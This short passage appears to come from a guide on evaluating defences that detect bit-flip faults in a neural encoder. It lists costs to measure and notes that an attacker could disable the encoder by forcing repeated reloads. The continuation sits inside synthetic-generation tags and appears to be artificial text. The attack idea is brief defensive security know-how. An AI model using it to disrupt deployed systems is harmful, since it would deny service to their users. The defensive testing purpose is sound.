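- **Costs on the real system.** The tester measures clean accuracy, memory and running time on the hardware that will run the encoder.

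Testing a defence that detects faults also requires measuring how long a flipped bit goes unrepaired, because the encoder produces wrong features until then, and how the system behaves under repeated faults. An attacker who can't corrupt the outputs for long may still be able to keep the encoder from working at all by forcing repeated reloads.
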